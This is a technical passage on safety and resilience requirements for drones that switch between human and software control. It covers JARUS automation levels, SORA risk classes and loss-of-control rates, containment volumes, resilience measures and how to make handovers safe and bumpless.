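# Safety and resilience requirements for drones that switch between human and autonomous control

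## How one drone flight is shared between people and software

A drone, or unmanned aircraft system (UAS), consists of an aircraft with no pilot on board, its control station and the radio link between them. Companies and public agencies use drones to inspect bridges and power lines, survey land, deliver parcels and search for missing people. Many of these flights combine manual and automatic control. Typically the software flies the aircraft to the place of work, a person steers it during the work, and the software flies it home. If the radio link fails, the software also has to end the flight safely on its own.

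At any moment, one controller, either a person or a program, holds control authority, meaning the aircraft executes only that controller's commands. The safety of the flight depends on how well each controller does its part and on the transfer of authority between them, which is much harder to get right.

### The parts of the system

The aircraft carries a battery, motors, usually a camera, and sensors that measure rotation (gyroscopes), acceleration (accelerometers), height (a barometer) and position (a satellite-navigation receiver). A small computer, the flight controller, reads the sensors and sets the speed of each motor. Some drones also carry a more powerful computer that maps the surroundings and plans routes around obstacles. The control station on the ground can be anything from a hand-held transmitter with two sticks to a desk with several screens. The operator is the person who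 flies or supervises the aircraft from it. (Lawyers call this person the remote pilot and use "operator" for the company or individual responsible for the operation.) The command link is the radio connection that carries the operator's commands to the aircraft and the aircraft's status back.

Patchett, Jump and Fisher (2015), in *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems*, included the control station in their definition of an unmanned air system and added that the pilot may at times be out of contact while on-board software flies the aircraft. Engineers call the command link lost once it has failed for longer than a set time. Patchett and his co-authors point out that even with a good link, a remote pilot may struggle to recognise a problem, find the right response and send it in time. Much of the work therefore has to happen on board.

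### Four loops, one inside another

A control loop measures some quantity, compares it with a target, acts to shrink the difference, and measures again. A multirotor drone, the common kind with four or more propellers, runs several of these loops, nested inside one another. The outermost is the mission loop, which selects the next place to go. The path loop compares that place with the drone's position and sets a target velocity. The velocity loop compares the target velocity with the actual one and sets a target tilt, since a multirotor moves sideways by leaning. The attitude loop, the innermost, compares the target tilt with the actual one and changes the motor speeds. The attitude loop typically repeats hundreds of times a second, and the velocity and path loops tens of times. The mission loop acts only when the drone reaches a point or something unexpected happens.

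In simplified form the chain between position and tilt is three lines of arithmetic:

v* = a (p* − p)
u* = b (v* − v)
tan θ* = u* / g

Here p is position, v velocity, u horizontal acceleration, θ the tilt angle and g gravity (9.8 m/s²). A star marks a target, and a and b are constants that engineers tune for each aircraft. Suppose the drone is 2 metres short of its point and moving towards it at 0.5 m/s, with a = 1 and b = 2 per second. The path loop sets a target velocity of 2 m/s. The drone is 1.5 m/s below that, so the velocity loop sets a target acceleration of 3 m/s². This requires a tilt of about 17 degrees, and the attitude loop tilts the aircraft to that angle. A fraction of a second later, the loops repeat the calculation with updated values. Real flight controllers also correct for steady wind and limit speed and tilt.

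A person controls a drone by supplying one of the starred quantities, and the software handles everything further in. A mode is a setting of the flight software that determines where the person's command enters the chain, and so which functions the person and the software each perform.

| Mode | The operator sets | The software works out |
|---|---|---|
| Direct stick control | tilt and thrust | motor speeds |
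| Position hold | velocity; with the sticks released, the drone stays put | tilt and motor speeds |
| Waypoint flight | a list of points | velocity, tilt and motor speeds |
| Supervised autonomy | a task and its limits, with the power to override | the points as well, and everything inside them |
| Full autonomy | a task, before the flight | everything, with no override |

In direct stick control, the software holds only the aircraft's angle, so the operator has to correct for wind. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) framework includes a similar mode called remote control. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) quotes its definition, in which a human controls the vehicle continuously from somewhere off it. Waypoint flight corresponds roughly to the mode NIST calls semi-autonomous. *Advanced Algorithms of Collision Free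 Navigation and Flocking for Autonomous UAVs* (2021) describes the operator in that mode as planning at a high level and intervening only for decisions beyond the vehicle's ability.

The same stick movement has quite different effects in neighbouring control modes. In position hold, pushing the stick halfway forward makes the drone settle at a steady speed. In direct stick control, the same push sets a tilt angle, and the drone keeps accelerating until air resistance balances the forward thrust. An operator who mistakes one mode for another (mode confusion) will therefore make a movement that suits the assumed mode but has the wrong effect in the actual one.

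### A thirty-minute inspection

An electricity company might inspect a power line with a 30-minute drone flight. The software launches the drone and flies it along the line for 8 minutes at 15 metres a second. The drone is then about 7 kilometres out and beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), where the operator cannot see it directly. At the pylon to be inspected, the operator takes over in position hold and spends 14 minutes moving the camera around insulators and clamps, a few metres from the conductors. The operator gives control back, and the software flies the drone home in 8 minutes and lands it.

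The software controls the drone's path for 16 of the flight's 30 minutes and its attitude for all 30, including the manual part. The operator decides what to photograph throughout. "Partial autonomy" and "mostly human control" therefore have a definite meaning only for a specific function and phase of flight. During the close inspection, for example, the operator controls velocity and the software controls tilt.

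A handover is any transfer of control authority, and this flight contains two. At the pylon, the software hands control to the person, which is called a takeover. When the close work ends, the person hands control back to the software. The company would need a third kind of handover, from one control station to another, if the line were so long that a second crew further along had to continue the flight. A company that flies twenty such inspections on each of 250 working days a year performs 10,000 planned handovers, so an error that occurs in one handover in a thousand would happen about ten times a year.

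During a flight, authority over the drone can lie with the operator, the mission software (the program that runs the planned task), or the fallback software. When the current controller can no longer be trusted, the fallback software carries out a simple action that people approved in advance: hold position, return, land, or end the flight. If the command link drops in minute 15, with the drone close to the wires, the operator's commands no longer arrive, and the mission software may have no plan that begins at that spot. The fallback software then takes over in an unscheduled handover.

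Flights shared between a pilot and software are now ordinary. DroneLife (2019) described mapping, surveying and delivery flights in which the pilot corrected heading or altitude by hand and the drone then resumed its programmed path. In police first-response programmes, a drone flies itself from a rooftop dock to the address of an emergency call, where an officer at a remote station can steer it. *Drone Normalization* (2026), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists quicker authorisation for first responders among the agency's achievements, along with its proposed rule for routine flights beyond visual line of sight.

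Shared control may be heading towards one person supervising several drones at once. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) presents a mixed-reality display for doing this in building inspection. Each drone can inspect automatically, follow waypoints that the operator edits in flight, or be flown by hand, and it returns home by itself when, for instance, its battery runs low. The operator can fly only one drone by hand at a time. Meanwhile the others carry on, and the software resolves conflicts between their routes or has them hold position or return if something critical happens. Six experienced pilots tried the system in simulation with fleets of up to 15 drones and managed five to ten while keeping a grasp of the situation. Because the test was simulated and had so few participants, these figures are a first indication at best. The design also increases the number of handovers,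 because the operator constantly moves among drones.

### Rating the function, not the aircraft

The best-developed scheme for describing how people and software share a drone flight comes from JARUS, the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems, a group of experts from the aviation authorities of 63 countries and the European Union's aviation agency. JARUS also publishes SORA, the risk assessment that European regulators use to set safety requirements for a drone operation. *JARUS methodology for evaluation of automation for UAS operations* (Bloch-Hansen, Llucia and colleagues, 2023) rates the automation of each function on a six-level scale and assesses what each level means for the manufacturer, the pilot, the regulator and others. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, sets out the levels in its consultation paper *Aviation autonomy* (2024).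 A summary of the methodology on the EU Drone Port website applies all six levels to one function, airspeed control.

| Level | Who performs the function | Airspeed control at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 Manual operation | the human, with no machine support | the pilot works the throttle with no airspeed reading |
| 1 Assisted operation | the human; the machine supplies information | a display gives the airspeed and its limits |
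| 2 Task reduction | the human, with the machine inside the loop to cut the workload | the pilot commands an airspeed; the machine adjusts the throttle |
| 3 Supervised automation | the machine; the human must monitor and intervene as required | the machine sets the airspeed; the pilot supervises |
| 4 Manage by exception | the machine; the human need not watch, but can intervene after an alert | the machine sets the airspeed and alerts the pilot if it passes set limits |
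| 5 Full automation | the machine; the human cannot intervene in real time | nobody expects the pilot to monitor or intervene |

The methodology's main division is between levels 2 and 3. The human controls the function up to level 2, and the machine controls it from level 3. Level 2 corresponds to the nested loops described earlier, where the person closes the outer loop and the software closes the inner one.

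On the power line flight, speed control is at level 3 during the transit, drops to 2 for the close inspection and goes back to 3 for the return. The choice of route goes from 3 to 0 and back. Keeping clear of the wires might go from 3 to 1 if the operator gets only a distance reading near the pylon. Attitude control stays at level 5 for the whole flight because no human could make hundreds of corrections a second. Battery monitoring could stay at 4 throughout. In these terms, a handover is the moment when some functions cross between levels 2 and 3 while others stay at the same level, and an operator who takes over needs to know which functions have crossed.

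An automation level also applies only within what JARUS calls the operational design domain, the conditions the makers designed the function for. Transit software rated level 3 in a light wind over open fields has no rating in a gale unless its makers designed it for gales.

Older scales rated the automation of the drone as a whole. *Infrastructural Requirements and Regulatory Challenges of a Sustainable Urban Air Mobility Ecosystem* (2022) recounts how Drone Industry Insights applied the car industry's six levels, from no automation to full automation, to drones. A single rating makes drones easy to compare, but it is not useful for a flight in which control shifts between the pilot and the software. In its *Whitepaper on the Automation of the Airspace Environment* (2024), JARUS objected that "systems aren't automated, rather functions are automated" and warned that its own levels could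 mislead people who applied them to a total system. It expects that some safety-related functions, such as being responsible for the safety of the operation, may never become fully autonomous.

The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) takes the same approach and sorts automated tasks into four categories. Assistive automation helps the pilot perform a task. Supervised automation performs it while the pilot watches, ready to take over. Alternative automation needs no watching while it runs, though the pilot can still do the task and must do it in conditions the automation cannot handle. Autonomous automation gives the pilot no way to perform the task. If the transit in the inspection flight is supervised, the operator should already be following the flight when the drone reaches the pylon. If it is alternative, the operator may be doing something else and has to turn their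 attention back to the flight first.

Dividing a flight into ten functions can leave the operator without an understanding of the whole aircraft, even if each function is well described and has a sensible level of automation. The FAA warns that the combined complexity of all the automated tasks can itself become a significant risk, because the pilot has to predict what the whole aircraft will do early enough to intervene. JARUS offers a related measure for functions where software can detect that it can no longer do the task and ask a person to take over. It counts these requests per hour of operation, and fewer requests indicate a more resilient function. The inspection flight's two planned handovers, equivalent to four per flight hour, would be in addition to these requests.

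### One label for the whole flight

The Law Commission argued in *Aviation autonomy* that the JARUS levels would be difficult to translate directly into legislation, because a pilot's legal duties are broader than any one function and somebody has to be responsible for the aircraft as a whole. The UK rules, which derive from European Union law, therefore recognise only two conditions. An operation is autonomous if the remote pilot cannot intervene in it, and otherwise it is remotely piloted. The definition appears to cover whole operations, not single phases.

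By that test, the power-line inspection is remotely piloted from take-off to landing, including the 16 minutes in which the software flies. According to the official guidance, even the automatic return after a lost link is not autonomous, because it is a pre-programmed emergency procedure. Nobody can intervene during that return, which is close to the wording of JARUS level 5. The two classifications are compatible because the legal one determines who is responsible for the flight, while engineers can use the JARUS level to see how much depends on the software at that stage.

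The legal scheme has a gap for flights that switch between remotely piloted and legally autonomous phases. In its final report, *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), the Law Commission recommended keeping the present definition of a remote pilot, which covers anyone able to intervene and change the aircraft's course. It also found that regulators and industry had hardly discussed flights that switch in this way, and that there was too little information to determine what safety would require of them. It therefore proposed no general change to permit such switching. If the government decides to permit it, the Commission wants the regulations amended, with supplementary frameworks that set the conditions for the transfer and name who is legally responsible before, during and after it. The inspection flight avoids this gap because its operator can intervene during the transit whenever the link is up.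 A company that removed that ability, so that one employee could look after more drones, would face the gap.

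## Safety as a limit on loss of control, and resilience as recovery

In the European Union, the power-line inspection falls into the "specific" category, which covers drone flights that are too risky for the general rules but do not need the certification required for passenger aircraft. The company must assess the risk, usually with the ten-step Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), and obtain an authorisation before it flies. JARUS released version 2.5 in May 2024 as *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted it in September 2025 in its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

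SORA treats safety as a limit on how often an operation may get out of control. Resilience is how much the aircraft can still do after a disturbance and how quickly it recovers. A flight that switches between human and autonomous control several times an hour needs both, because some handovers will go wrong.

### From a death rate to a loss-of-control rate

EASA's targets protect people not involved in the operation. On the ground, drones should cause fewer than one death per million flight hours. In airspace where pilots mostly avoid each other by looking out, there should be fewer than one mid-air collision with a manned aircraft per 10 million flight hours. Where air traffic services keep aircraft apart, the limit is one per billion flight hours. EASA chose these values so that drones would pose no greater risk to bystanders than manned aviation does.

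The targets cover only deaths and mid-air collisions. Damage to the power line falls outside SORA, and EASA wants it assessed separately, together with whoever is responsible for the infrastructure. An inspection company can therefore fully satisfy SORA without assessing the damage its customer probably fears most.

Most crashes kill nobody, so the ground target leaves room for many losses of control over empty land and very few over a city:

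losses of control per hour × deaths per loss of control ≤ 10⁻⁶

SORA uses two classes to estimate the danger to people. The ground risk class runs from 1 to 10 and depends on the drone's size, its top speed and the most densely populated part of the route. The operator can lower this class, for example with a parachute or by showing that buildings shelter most of the people below. The air risk class, from a to d, rises with the chance of meeting manned aircraft. The two classes together determine the Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL), from I to VI.

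For example, an inspection drone less than a metre across, with a top speed of 25 m/s, might fly where manned aircraft are rare. Over farmland with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre, it has ground risk class 3, which leads to SAIL II. If one stretch of the line it inspects crosses a suburb with 4,000 people per square kilometre, the class rises to 5 and the level to SAIL IV. Credit for the shelter buildings provide might lower the level to SAIL III, but in this example the company claims no credit and flies at SAIL IV.

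| SAIL | Allowed losses of control | Losses of control per death, if the ground target is just met |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1 in 10 flight hours | 100,000 |
| II | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| III | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| IV | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| V | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| VI | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

EASA's guidance for designers, *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2510* (2024), puts the allowed rate for SAIL IV "in the order of" 10⁻⁴ per flight hour, including crew errors and planning mistakes. EASA's *Comment-Response Document (CRD) to Proposed MoC Light-UAS 2510-01 SAIL V and VI* gives the figures for those two levels, and a technical paper, *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment*, gives the one for SAIL II. The hours of failure-free flight testing that EASA sets for SAIL I to III fit the same tenfold steps.

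EASA describes the SAIL as "not quantitative". A company at SAIL IV has to meet 17 operational safety objectives, each to a set standard, on subjects such as maintenance, crew training, the radio link and human error. It does not have to show that it loses control no more than once in 10,000 hours. Regulators presume that an operation meeting the objectives will stay within that rate. The rates are best read as the reasoning behind the requirements, and a flight record could show that the presumption was wrong.

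The standard for each objective is its robustness, which combines integrity and assurance. Integrity is how much a measure reduces the risk, and assurance is how firmly the company has shown that it does. For low assurance, the company makes a declaration. For medium, it also provides evidence, and for high, the authority or a body it designates verifies the claim. Robustness equals the lower of the two, so an excellent automatic return function backed only by the company's word has low robustness. This rule suits flights that switch between human and autonomous control, because a handover procedure can look sound on paper before anyone has tried it with a tired operator.

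When EASA consulted on its guidance for SAIL V and VI, several companies and authorities objected that the thresholds were arbitrary and overly conservative compared with manned aviation. EASA replied that rules for manned aircraft mainly protect the people on board, whereas drone rules have to protect the people underneath. An older JARUS method started from the accident rates of comparable manned aircraft and set a minimum standard of one accident in 10,000 hours for drones with no manned equivalent. SORA starts from deaths on the ground. Both methods give 10⁻⁴ at SAIL IV, so the dispute matters much less for the inspection flight than for deliveries over a city centre.

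### States, procedures and volumes

A safety limit on loss of control depends on what counts as losing control. SORA divides an operation into two states, in control and loss of control, and splits the first into normal and abnormal situations.

| Situation | What it means | Procedures | On the inspection flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | the flight goes to plan | standard | the drone follows the line |
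| Abnormal | the plan no longer works, but nobody is in immediate danger | contingency | the link drops and the drone flies home |
| Loss of control | no contingency procedure can handle the situation, or its outcome depends largely on luck | emergency | a motor fails and the drone starts to fall |

Contingency procedures bring the flight back to normal or end it safely. Emergency procedures either regain control or limit the harm until the flight is over. Slides from an EASA (2023) workshop on the then-draft version 2.5 list manual control as a contingency procedure, alongside returning home and landing at a chosen site. On the inspection flight, taking manual control is a standard procedure at the pylon, where the operator expects it and has prepared for it, but a contingency procedure during the transit, where the need for it comes as a surprise.

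Loss of control of the operation covers more than loss of control of the aircraft. EASA includes cases in which a pilot or an automatic system mistakenly flies a drone that is working properly into an obstacle. For example, an operator who confuses position hold with direct stick control and lets the drone drift into an electrical conductor has lost control of the operation, even though the drone responded correctly to every command.

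Each state has a matching region of space. The flight geography is where the operator plans to fly. The contingency volume surrounds it, and a drone that enters this volume is always in an abnormal situation. Together they form the operational volume. A drone that leaves the operational volume is out of control by definition, and it should come down within the ground risk buffer, a strip of land around the volume. The adjacent ground area, where a runaway drone might crash, is beyond the buffer.

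For the power line, the company might plan a corridor 40 metres high and add 60 metres of contingency volume on each side and 20 metres on top. The operational volume is then 60 metres high, and under the simplest rule the ground risk buffer must be at least as wide as the volume is high. The adjacent area reaches as far as the drone can fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 kilometres. At 25 m/s the drone would fly 4.5 kilometres, so the minimum applies.

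EASA also limits how often a drone may leave the operational volume. One way to meet the low and medium containment levels is to show that this happens less than once per 1,000 flight hours, while the limit for the high level is once per 10,000. Dutch operators dispute the assumption behind such figures. According to Unmanned Airspace's *Dutch RPAS association finds flyaway risk is significantly less than previously accepted*, the operators' association DCRO found about one departure per 100,000 hours in 1.4 million hours of flight logs, which implies roughly 14 events.

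That is a large sample, but it comes from professional crews working to audited procedures, and the result depends on those crews having logged every departure. The association also has an interest in a low estimate. In *Probability of UAS Flyaway* (2025), DCRO complains that regulators who overestimate the danger push operators into buying flight termination systems, which are meant to end a flight deliberately but can also end one by mistake. EASA partly agrees, since it counts an erroneous termination as a loss of control.

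### In control while nobody watches

EASA considers an operation in control when "the remote crew can manage the current flight situation" without putting anyone outside the operation in immediate danger. This definition works well for a pilot with both hands on the sticks but is harder to apply to the eight-minute transit, when the software flies and the operator may be answering a call.

| During the transit | Can the crew manage the situation? | Can a contingency procedure handle it? | State under SORA |
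|---|---|---|---|
| Link up, operator watching | yes | yes | in control |
| Link up, operator busy, drone on course | once the operator looks | yes | in control, if "can" means "could if needed" |
| Link up, operator busy, drone leaving its corridor | perhaps too late | yes, if someone or something starts it in time | depends on the time left |
| Link lost, automatic return running | no | yes | neither definition fits |

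In the last row, the operation is not in control because the crew can do nothing, but it is not a loss of control either because a contingency procedure is handling the situation. SORA has no third state. EASA's glossary suggests a solution, since its contingency procedures include those that the aircraft executes itself "in case of autonomous flights", but the inspection is not legally autonomous. The sensible reading is that a pre-programmed return counts as the crew managing the situation in advance. Without this reading, every lost link would count as a loss of control, and only one is allowed in 10,000 hours.

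The third row is the more dangerous one, and the answer there depends on time. Suppose the software fails and the drone turns and flies straight out of the corridor at 15 m/s. The contingency volume is 60 metres wide, and braking at 5 m/s² takes 22.5 metres. The drone covers the remaining 37.5 metres in 2.5 seconds. An operator who is looking elsewhere is unlikely to notice the problem, understand it and send a command in that time. If the drone instead drifts off course at an angle of 10 degrees, it approaches the boundary at about 2.6 m/s, and the same operator has some 23 seconds, which is enough to respond.

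A flight with nobody watching is therefore in control only if a contingency procedure can start and finish inside the contingency volume, whether the crew or software runs it. To meet this condition, the company can widen the volume, slow the drone down, or let software start the procedure. EASA already expects the outer limit of the volume to allow for system and human delays, so the calculation is consistent with the method, even though the definition of "in control" mentions only the crew.

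EASA requires the remote pilot to monitor the drone's course during automatic flight and remain able to change it at any time, so an operator who is not watching is not doing the job. But EASA also accepts that automation may reduce the pilot's workload so far that some operations allow no intervention at all, and the JARUS automation scale includes a level at which the human need not watch until an alert sounds. *Regulatory Frameworks and Development Standards for Civilian Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Aniculaesei, 2026) reports that the researcher Nawaz questions whether the concept of a remote pilot still suits increasingly autonomous drones. Aniculaesei's own finding is that approval of an operation does not translate directly into requirements for its software. For example, a programmer cannot implement "the crew can manage" until someone has expressed it in seconds and metres.

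SORA's vocabulary does not help much either, because EASA's glossary defines handover only as the transfer from one control station to another. It has no term for the two transfers between person and software on every inspection flight.

### A budget for each handover

How often may a handover end in loss of control? SORA does not set a figure, but it is possible to work one out in the way EASA works out limits for technical faults. At SAIL V, EASA starts with the allowed rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, assigns 10% of it to technical failures and divides the result among ten failure conditions that could kill. Each condition may then occur at most 10⁻⁷ times per hour. The same steps for handovers at SAIL IV give:

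limit per handover = allowed rate × share for handovers ÷ handovers per hour
= 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 ÷ 4
= 2.5 × 10⁻⁶

This is one loss of control in 400,000 handovers. Only the 10⁻⁴ comes from EASA, which states it as an order of magnitude. The four handovers per hour come from the inspection flight. The tenth is illustrative, and no regulator has adopted it. The calculation also assumes that all handovers are equally risky, although taking over a few metres from live conductors is surely riskier than giving control back to the software in open air.

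The company plans 10,000 handovers a year over 2,500 flight hours. If it operated exactly at the limit, it would lose control of an operation on average once every four years from all causes, and once every 40 years because of a handover. These events are too rare for any company to tell from its own record whether it meets the limit.

The limit per handover depends considerably on the assumptions. If lost links add one unscheduled handover per hour, it falls to 2 × 10⁻⁶. If flights last an hour instead of 30 minutes, still with two handovers, it rises to 5 × 10⁻⁶, even though the handovers are no safer. Rates per flight hour make long flights look safer, so a rate per handover is more informative when handovers are frequent.

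The weakest number is the share of losses of control attributed to technical failures. EASA puts it at a tenth and attributes the rest to operational causes such as crew errors. It acknowledges that system failures may play a larger part in highly automated drones, but says there is no data to support a different split. Handovers can fail in either way. A mode switch that sticks is a technical failure and an operator misreading the mode display is an operational error, but both can end with the drone hitting the same power line. Unless someone assigns handovers their own share, the people analysing technical failures and those analysing operational errors may each leave them to the other.

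Engineers at IRT Saint Exupéry, a French research institute, drew up a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the faults that could cause it, for a drone with manual and automatic modes. They allowed 4 × 10⁻⁶ for a wrong selection of manual mode. If this is a rate per flight hour, as is usual in aviation, then in the worst case, where every wrong selection ends in loss of control, equipment faults at the switch could account for 40% of the 10⁻⁵ per hour that this report allows for all handover failures.

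*A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) sets a much stricter target. Its search-and-rescue mission is also at SAIL IV, but its design target for an uncontrolled crash of one drone is below 10⁻⁷ per hour, a thousand times lower than SORA's figure. The stated reason is that a runaway drone could enter civil airspace or hit the rest of the swarm. If handovers are again allotted a tenth of the target and there are four per hour, this would leave 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per handover.

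Meeting even the milder limit does not require perfect handovers. A handover leads to loss of control only if something goes wrong and nobody, and no software, puts it right:

loss of control per handover = errors per handover × share of errors not recovered

If one handover in a thousand goes wrong, the company can stay within the limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ uncorrected errors per handover as long as no more than one error in 400 goes uncorrected.

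| SAIL | Limit per handover | Share of errors the flight must recover from |
|---|---|---|
| III | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 97.5% |
| IV | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.75% |
| V | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 99.975% |

Halving the number of errors or halving the share that go unrecovered has the same effect on whether a drone meets the limit on loss of control. Resilience is the ability to recover from errors, and engineers usually have more room to improve recovery than prevention, for example by having the drone hold its position whenever it is unclear who is in control.

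### Measuring how well a flight recovers

Resilience engineering grew out of research on accidents in aviation, nuclear power and medicine. Erik Hollnagel, one of its founders, defined resilience in *Resilience Engineering in Practice* (2011) as a system's ability to adjust how it works before, during or after a disturbance, so that it can keep up the required operations in expected and unexpected conditions. He said this involves four abilities: responding to what happens, monitoring what might soon matter, anticipating later developments, and learning from experience. In drone operations, the system includes people as well as the aircraft. A drone that lands safely after losing its link has responded, but only the company can learn from the event and move the next route away from the hill that blocked the signal.

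EASA's glossary defines reliability and robustness but not resilience. Reliability is the probability that an item performs its function under specified conditions, without failure, for a specified time. One drone might have a radio link that fails once in 10,000 hours and crash every time it does, while another loses its link once an hour and recovers in 9,999 cases out of 10,000. Both lose control once in 10,000 hours, so they rate the same on SORA's scale. Only the second is resilient, at least to lost links, although its link is far less reliable. Its operator also sees the recovery work every hour, whereas the first drone's operator may go for years without discovering that the drone cannot recover.

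Robustness has two meanings. In SORA, it is a grade for a safety measure and the evidence behind it. In resilience research, it usually means the ability to withstand disturbances that the designers foresaw. A drone built for gusts of up to 12 m/s is robust to those gusts in this second sense. It is also resilient if, in a 14 m/s gust, it can slow down, descend or land instead of falling out of control.

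Engineers can put numbers on some of this. One measure is the function retained: the worst level of performance after a disturbance, as a fraction of normal. Another is the time to recover. Michel Bruneau and colleagues combined the two for earthquake engineering in *A Framework to Quantitatively Assess and Enhance the Seismic Resilience of Communities* (2003), by adding up the lost performance over the whole recovery. With Q(t) as the fraction of normal performance at time t, the total is

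lost function = ∫ (1 − Q(t)) dt

and a smaller total means more resilience.

Suppose two drones normally stay within 0.5 metres of their hover point beside the pylon. When the error is larger than that, performance (Q) is 0.5 metres divided by the actual error. After a lost link, drone A strays 2 metres, so Q falls to 0.25, and it returns to normal steadily over 6 seconds. Drone B strays only 1 metre, so Q falls to 0.5, but it needs 20 seconds to recover. The lost function is 2.25 seconds for A and 5 seconds for B, so A looks more than twice as good. But if the nearest conductor is 1.5 metres away, A hits it and B does not. Close to an obstacle, the function retained matters more than any combined score. Over an open field, the recovery time may matter more because the battery is running down. A single resilience score is therefore of little use until someone specifies which function is essential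 in each phase of flight.

The third measure, and the input to the handover calculation, is the share of disturbances a flight survives. Testers can estimate it by deliberately causing disturbances, such as a frozen display, a wrong mode or a link that drops halfway through a takeover, and counting how often the flight stays in control. To show with 95% confidence that flights stay in control after at least 99.75% of handover errors, they would need about 1,200 trials with no loss of control. Waiting for errors to occur naturally, at one per thousand handovers, would take about 1.2 million handovers, or 120 years of the company's flying.

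### Can a regulator certify resilience?

Critics, including some within the field, often say that resilience is too vague to certify. *Four Concepts for Resilience and the Implications for the Future of Resilience Engineering* (2015), by David Woods, another of the field's founders, identifies four ways people use the word: recovering from a shock, being robust, extending a system's abilities when a surprise goes beyond what it was built for, and staying adaptable over the long term. Before approving a "resilient" drone, an inspector would have to ask which meaning the manufacturer intends.

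A harder problem is that resilience is supposed to cover unexpected events, but every test uses a disturbance that somebody thought of. A drone that survives all 1,200 trials has shown that it recovers from those kinds of error, but it may not recover from a kind that nobody on the test team imagined. Critics can fairly conclude that the most interesting part of the definition cannot be tested, and that the rest only renames ordinary fault tolerance.

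Regulators already require some protection against causes they have not listed. In *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2510* (2025), EASA tells designers of drones for SAIL V and VI operations to assume that any single element may fail during any flight, however improbable the failure, and to make sure that the result is not catastrophic. The designer does not need to know why the element failed. EASA also calls for safety margins to cover "undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions". At SORA's medium and high containment levels, no single failure of the drone or of an external system it relies on, whatever the cause, may take the drone beyond the ground risk buffer. These requirements concern effects, so an inspector can check them without a complete list of causes.

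For a flight that switches between controllers, an equivalent rule would be "no single error during a handover, by the person or the software, may lead to loss of control". This rule doesn't cover combinations of problems, such as losing the link just as the operator picks the wrong mode. Such combinations probably cause many of the surprises. Testers can cover some of them by drawing disturbances at random from a large set, or by having people outside the design team choose them in secret. Neither method covers disturbances that nobody foresaw, but both make it harder for a manufacturer to prepare only for known tests.

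The vagueness about what resilience means is easier to deal with, because a company can make a specific claim instead of certifying that its drone is resilient in general. For example, it can claim that after losing its link beside a pylon, the drone stays within 1 metre of its position and recovers within 20 seconds in at least 99.75% of cases. A regulator can accept or reject each part of this claim on the evidence.

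EASA names induced-failure tests as a possible way to support several of SORA's objectives. In these tests, testers deliberately break something, and the drone passes if neither control nor containment is lost. EASA has left the tests out of the current requirements because European authorities are still working out how to run them. Until they decide, an operator who wants credit for good recovery has to propose it case by case.

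## Handing control from one controller to another

A company that wants credit for recovering from handover errors first has to define a correct handover. The most detailed evidence on handovers comes from two large military drones, the MQ-1 Predator and the MQ-9 Reaper (or Predator B), because US investigators have reconstructed several of their accidents almost second by second. An MQ-9 has a 66-foot wingspan and cannot hover, so its heights and speeds do not apply to an inspection drone, but inspection drone crews can make the same mistakes.

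### The sequence

A safe handover consists of a request, a readiness check, a transfer to exactly one controller, a confirmation, and a period in which either side can undo the transfer. The designers also have to decide in advance what happens if any step fails. For the takeover at the pylon, the sequence might look like this:

| Step | At the pylon | If the step fails |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The mission software brings the drone to a hover and asks the operator to take over velocity control | The software keeps hovering and flies home when the battery reaches its reserve |
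| Readiness check | The operator accepts; software checks the link in both directions, the selected mode and the stick positions | The mission software keeps control and displays the mismatch |
| Transfer | The flight controller starts executing the operator's commands and, in the same step, stops executing the mission software's | The mission software keeps control |
| Confirmation | The drone reports its new controller and mode; the operator nudges the stick and watches the drone respond | The fallback software holds position |
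| Reversal period | The mission software keeps a plan ready that starts from the drone's present position; one button gives control back | The fallback software holds position |

A transfer can leave the drone with two controllers or with none. To prevent both, the drone should keep the only record of who is in control. One method is a counter that goes up by one at every transfer. Each command includes a counter value, and the drone executes only commands with the current value, so a late command from the old controller has no effect.

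The confirmation step is harder because messages can get lost. If the operator accepts and the drone switches over, but the drone's reply never arrives, the operator does not know who is flying. If the drone waits for the operator to acknowledge its reply, the doubt only moves to the other end. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem and have proved that no number of messages removes the doubt. Designers can still make the doubt harmless by having a control station stop sending commands if it receives no confirmation within a second or so. The drone then treats the link as lost and starts its fallback.

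### Matching the new controller to the old one

At the moment of transfer, t₀, the old controller is commanding some output u, such as an acceleration or a throttle setting. The new controller may command a different one:

jump = u_new(t₀) − u_old(t₀)

Control engineers call a transfer without a jump "bumpless". The velocity loop shows how software can achieve this. In full, the loop has an extra term, I, which builds up slowly to cancel steady disturbances such as wind:

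u* = b (v* − v) + I

Suppose the drone is hovering beside the pylon in a strong wind and has to lean 15 degrees to stay in place. This takes an acceleration of 9.8 × tan 15°, or about 2.6 m/s². The velocity error is zero, so I supplies all of it. If the takeover starts a fresh controller with I = 0, the drone levels out and the wind pushes it away. With the earlier constants (a = 1 and b = 2 per second), it comes to rest about 1.3 metres downwind and stays there until I has built up again. That is too far if the nearest conductor is 1.5 metres away. The remedy is to calculate the starting value of I from the old controller's last output:

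I(t₀) = u_old(t₀) − b (v* − v)

Here the integral term I starts at 2.6 m/s², and the drone does not move. The software also has to set the new target position to the drone's current position.

Levers are more awkward than software, because a lever stays wherever somebody last left it. The designer can block the transfer until the lever agrees with the aircraft, or fit a motor that moves the lever to the right place. A third option is to fade the difference out over a few seconds, with s rising from 0 to 1:

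u = u_new + (1 − s) (u_old(t₀) − u_new(t₀))

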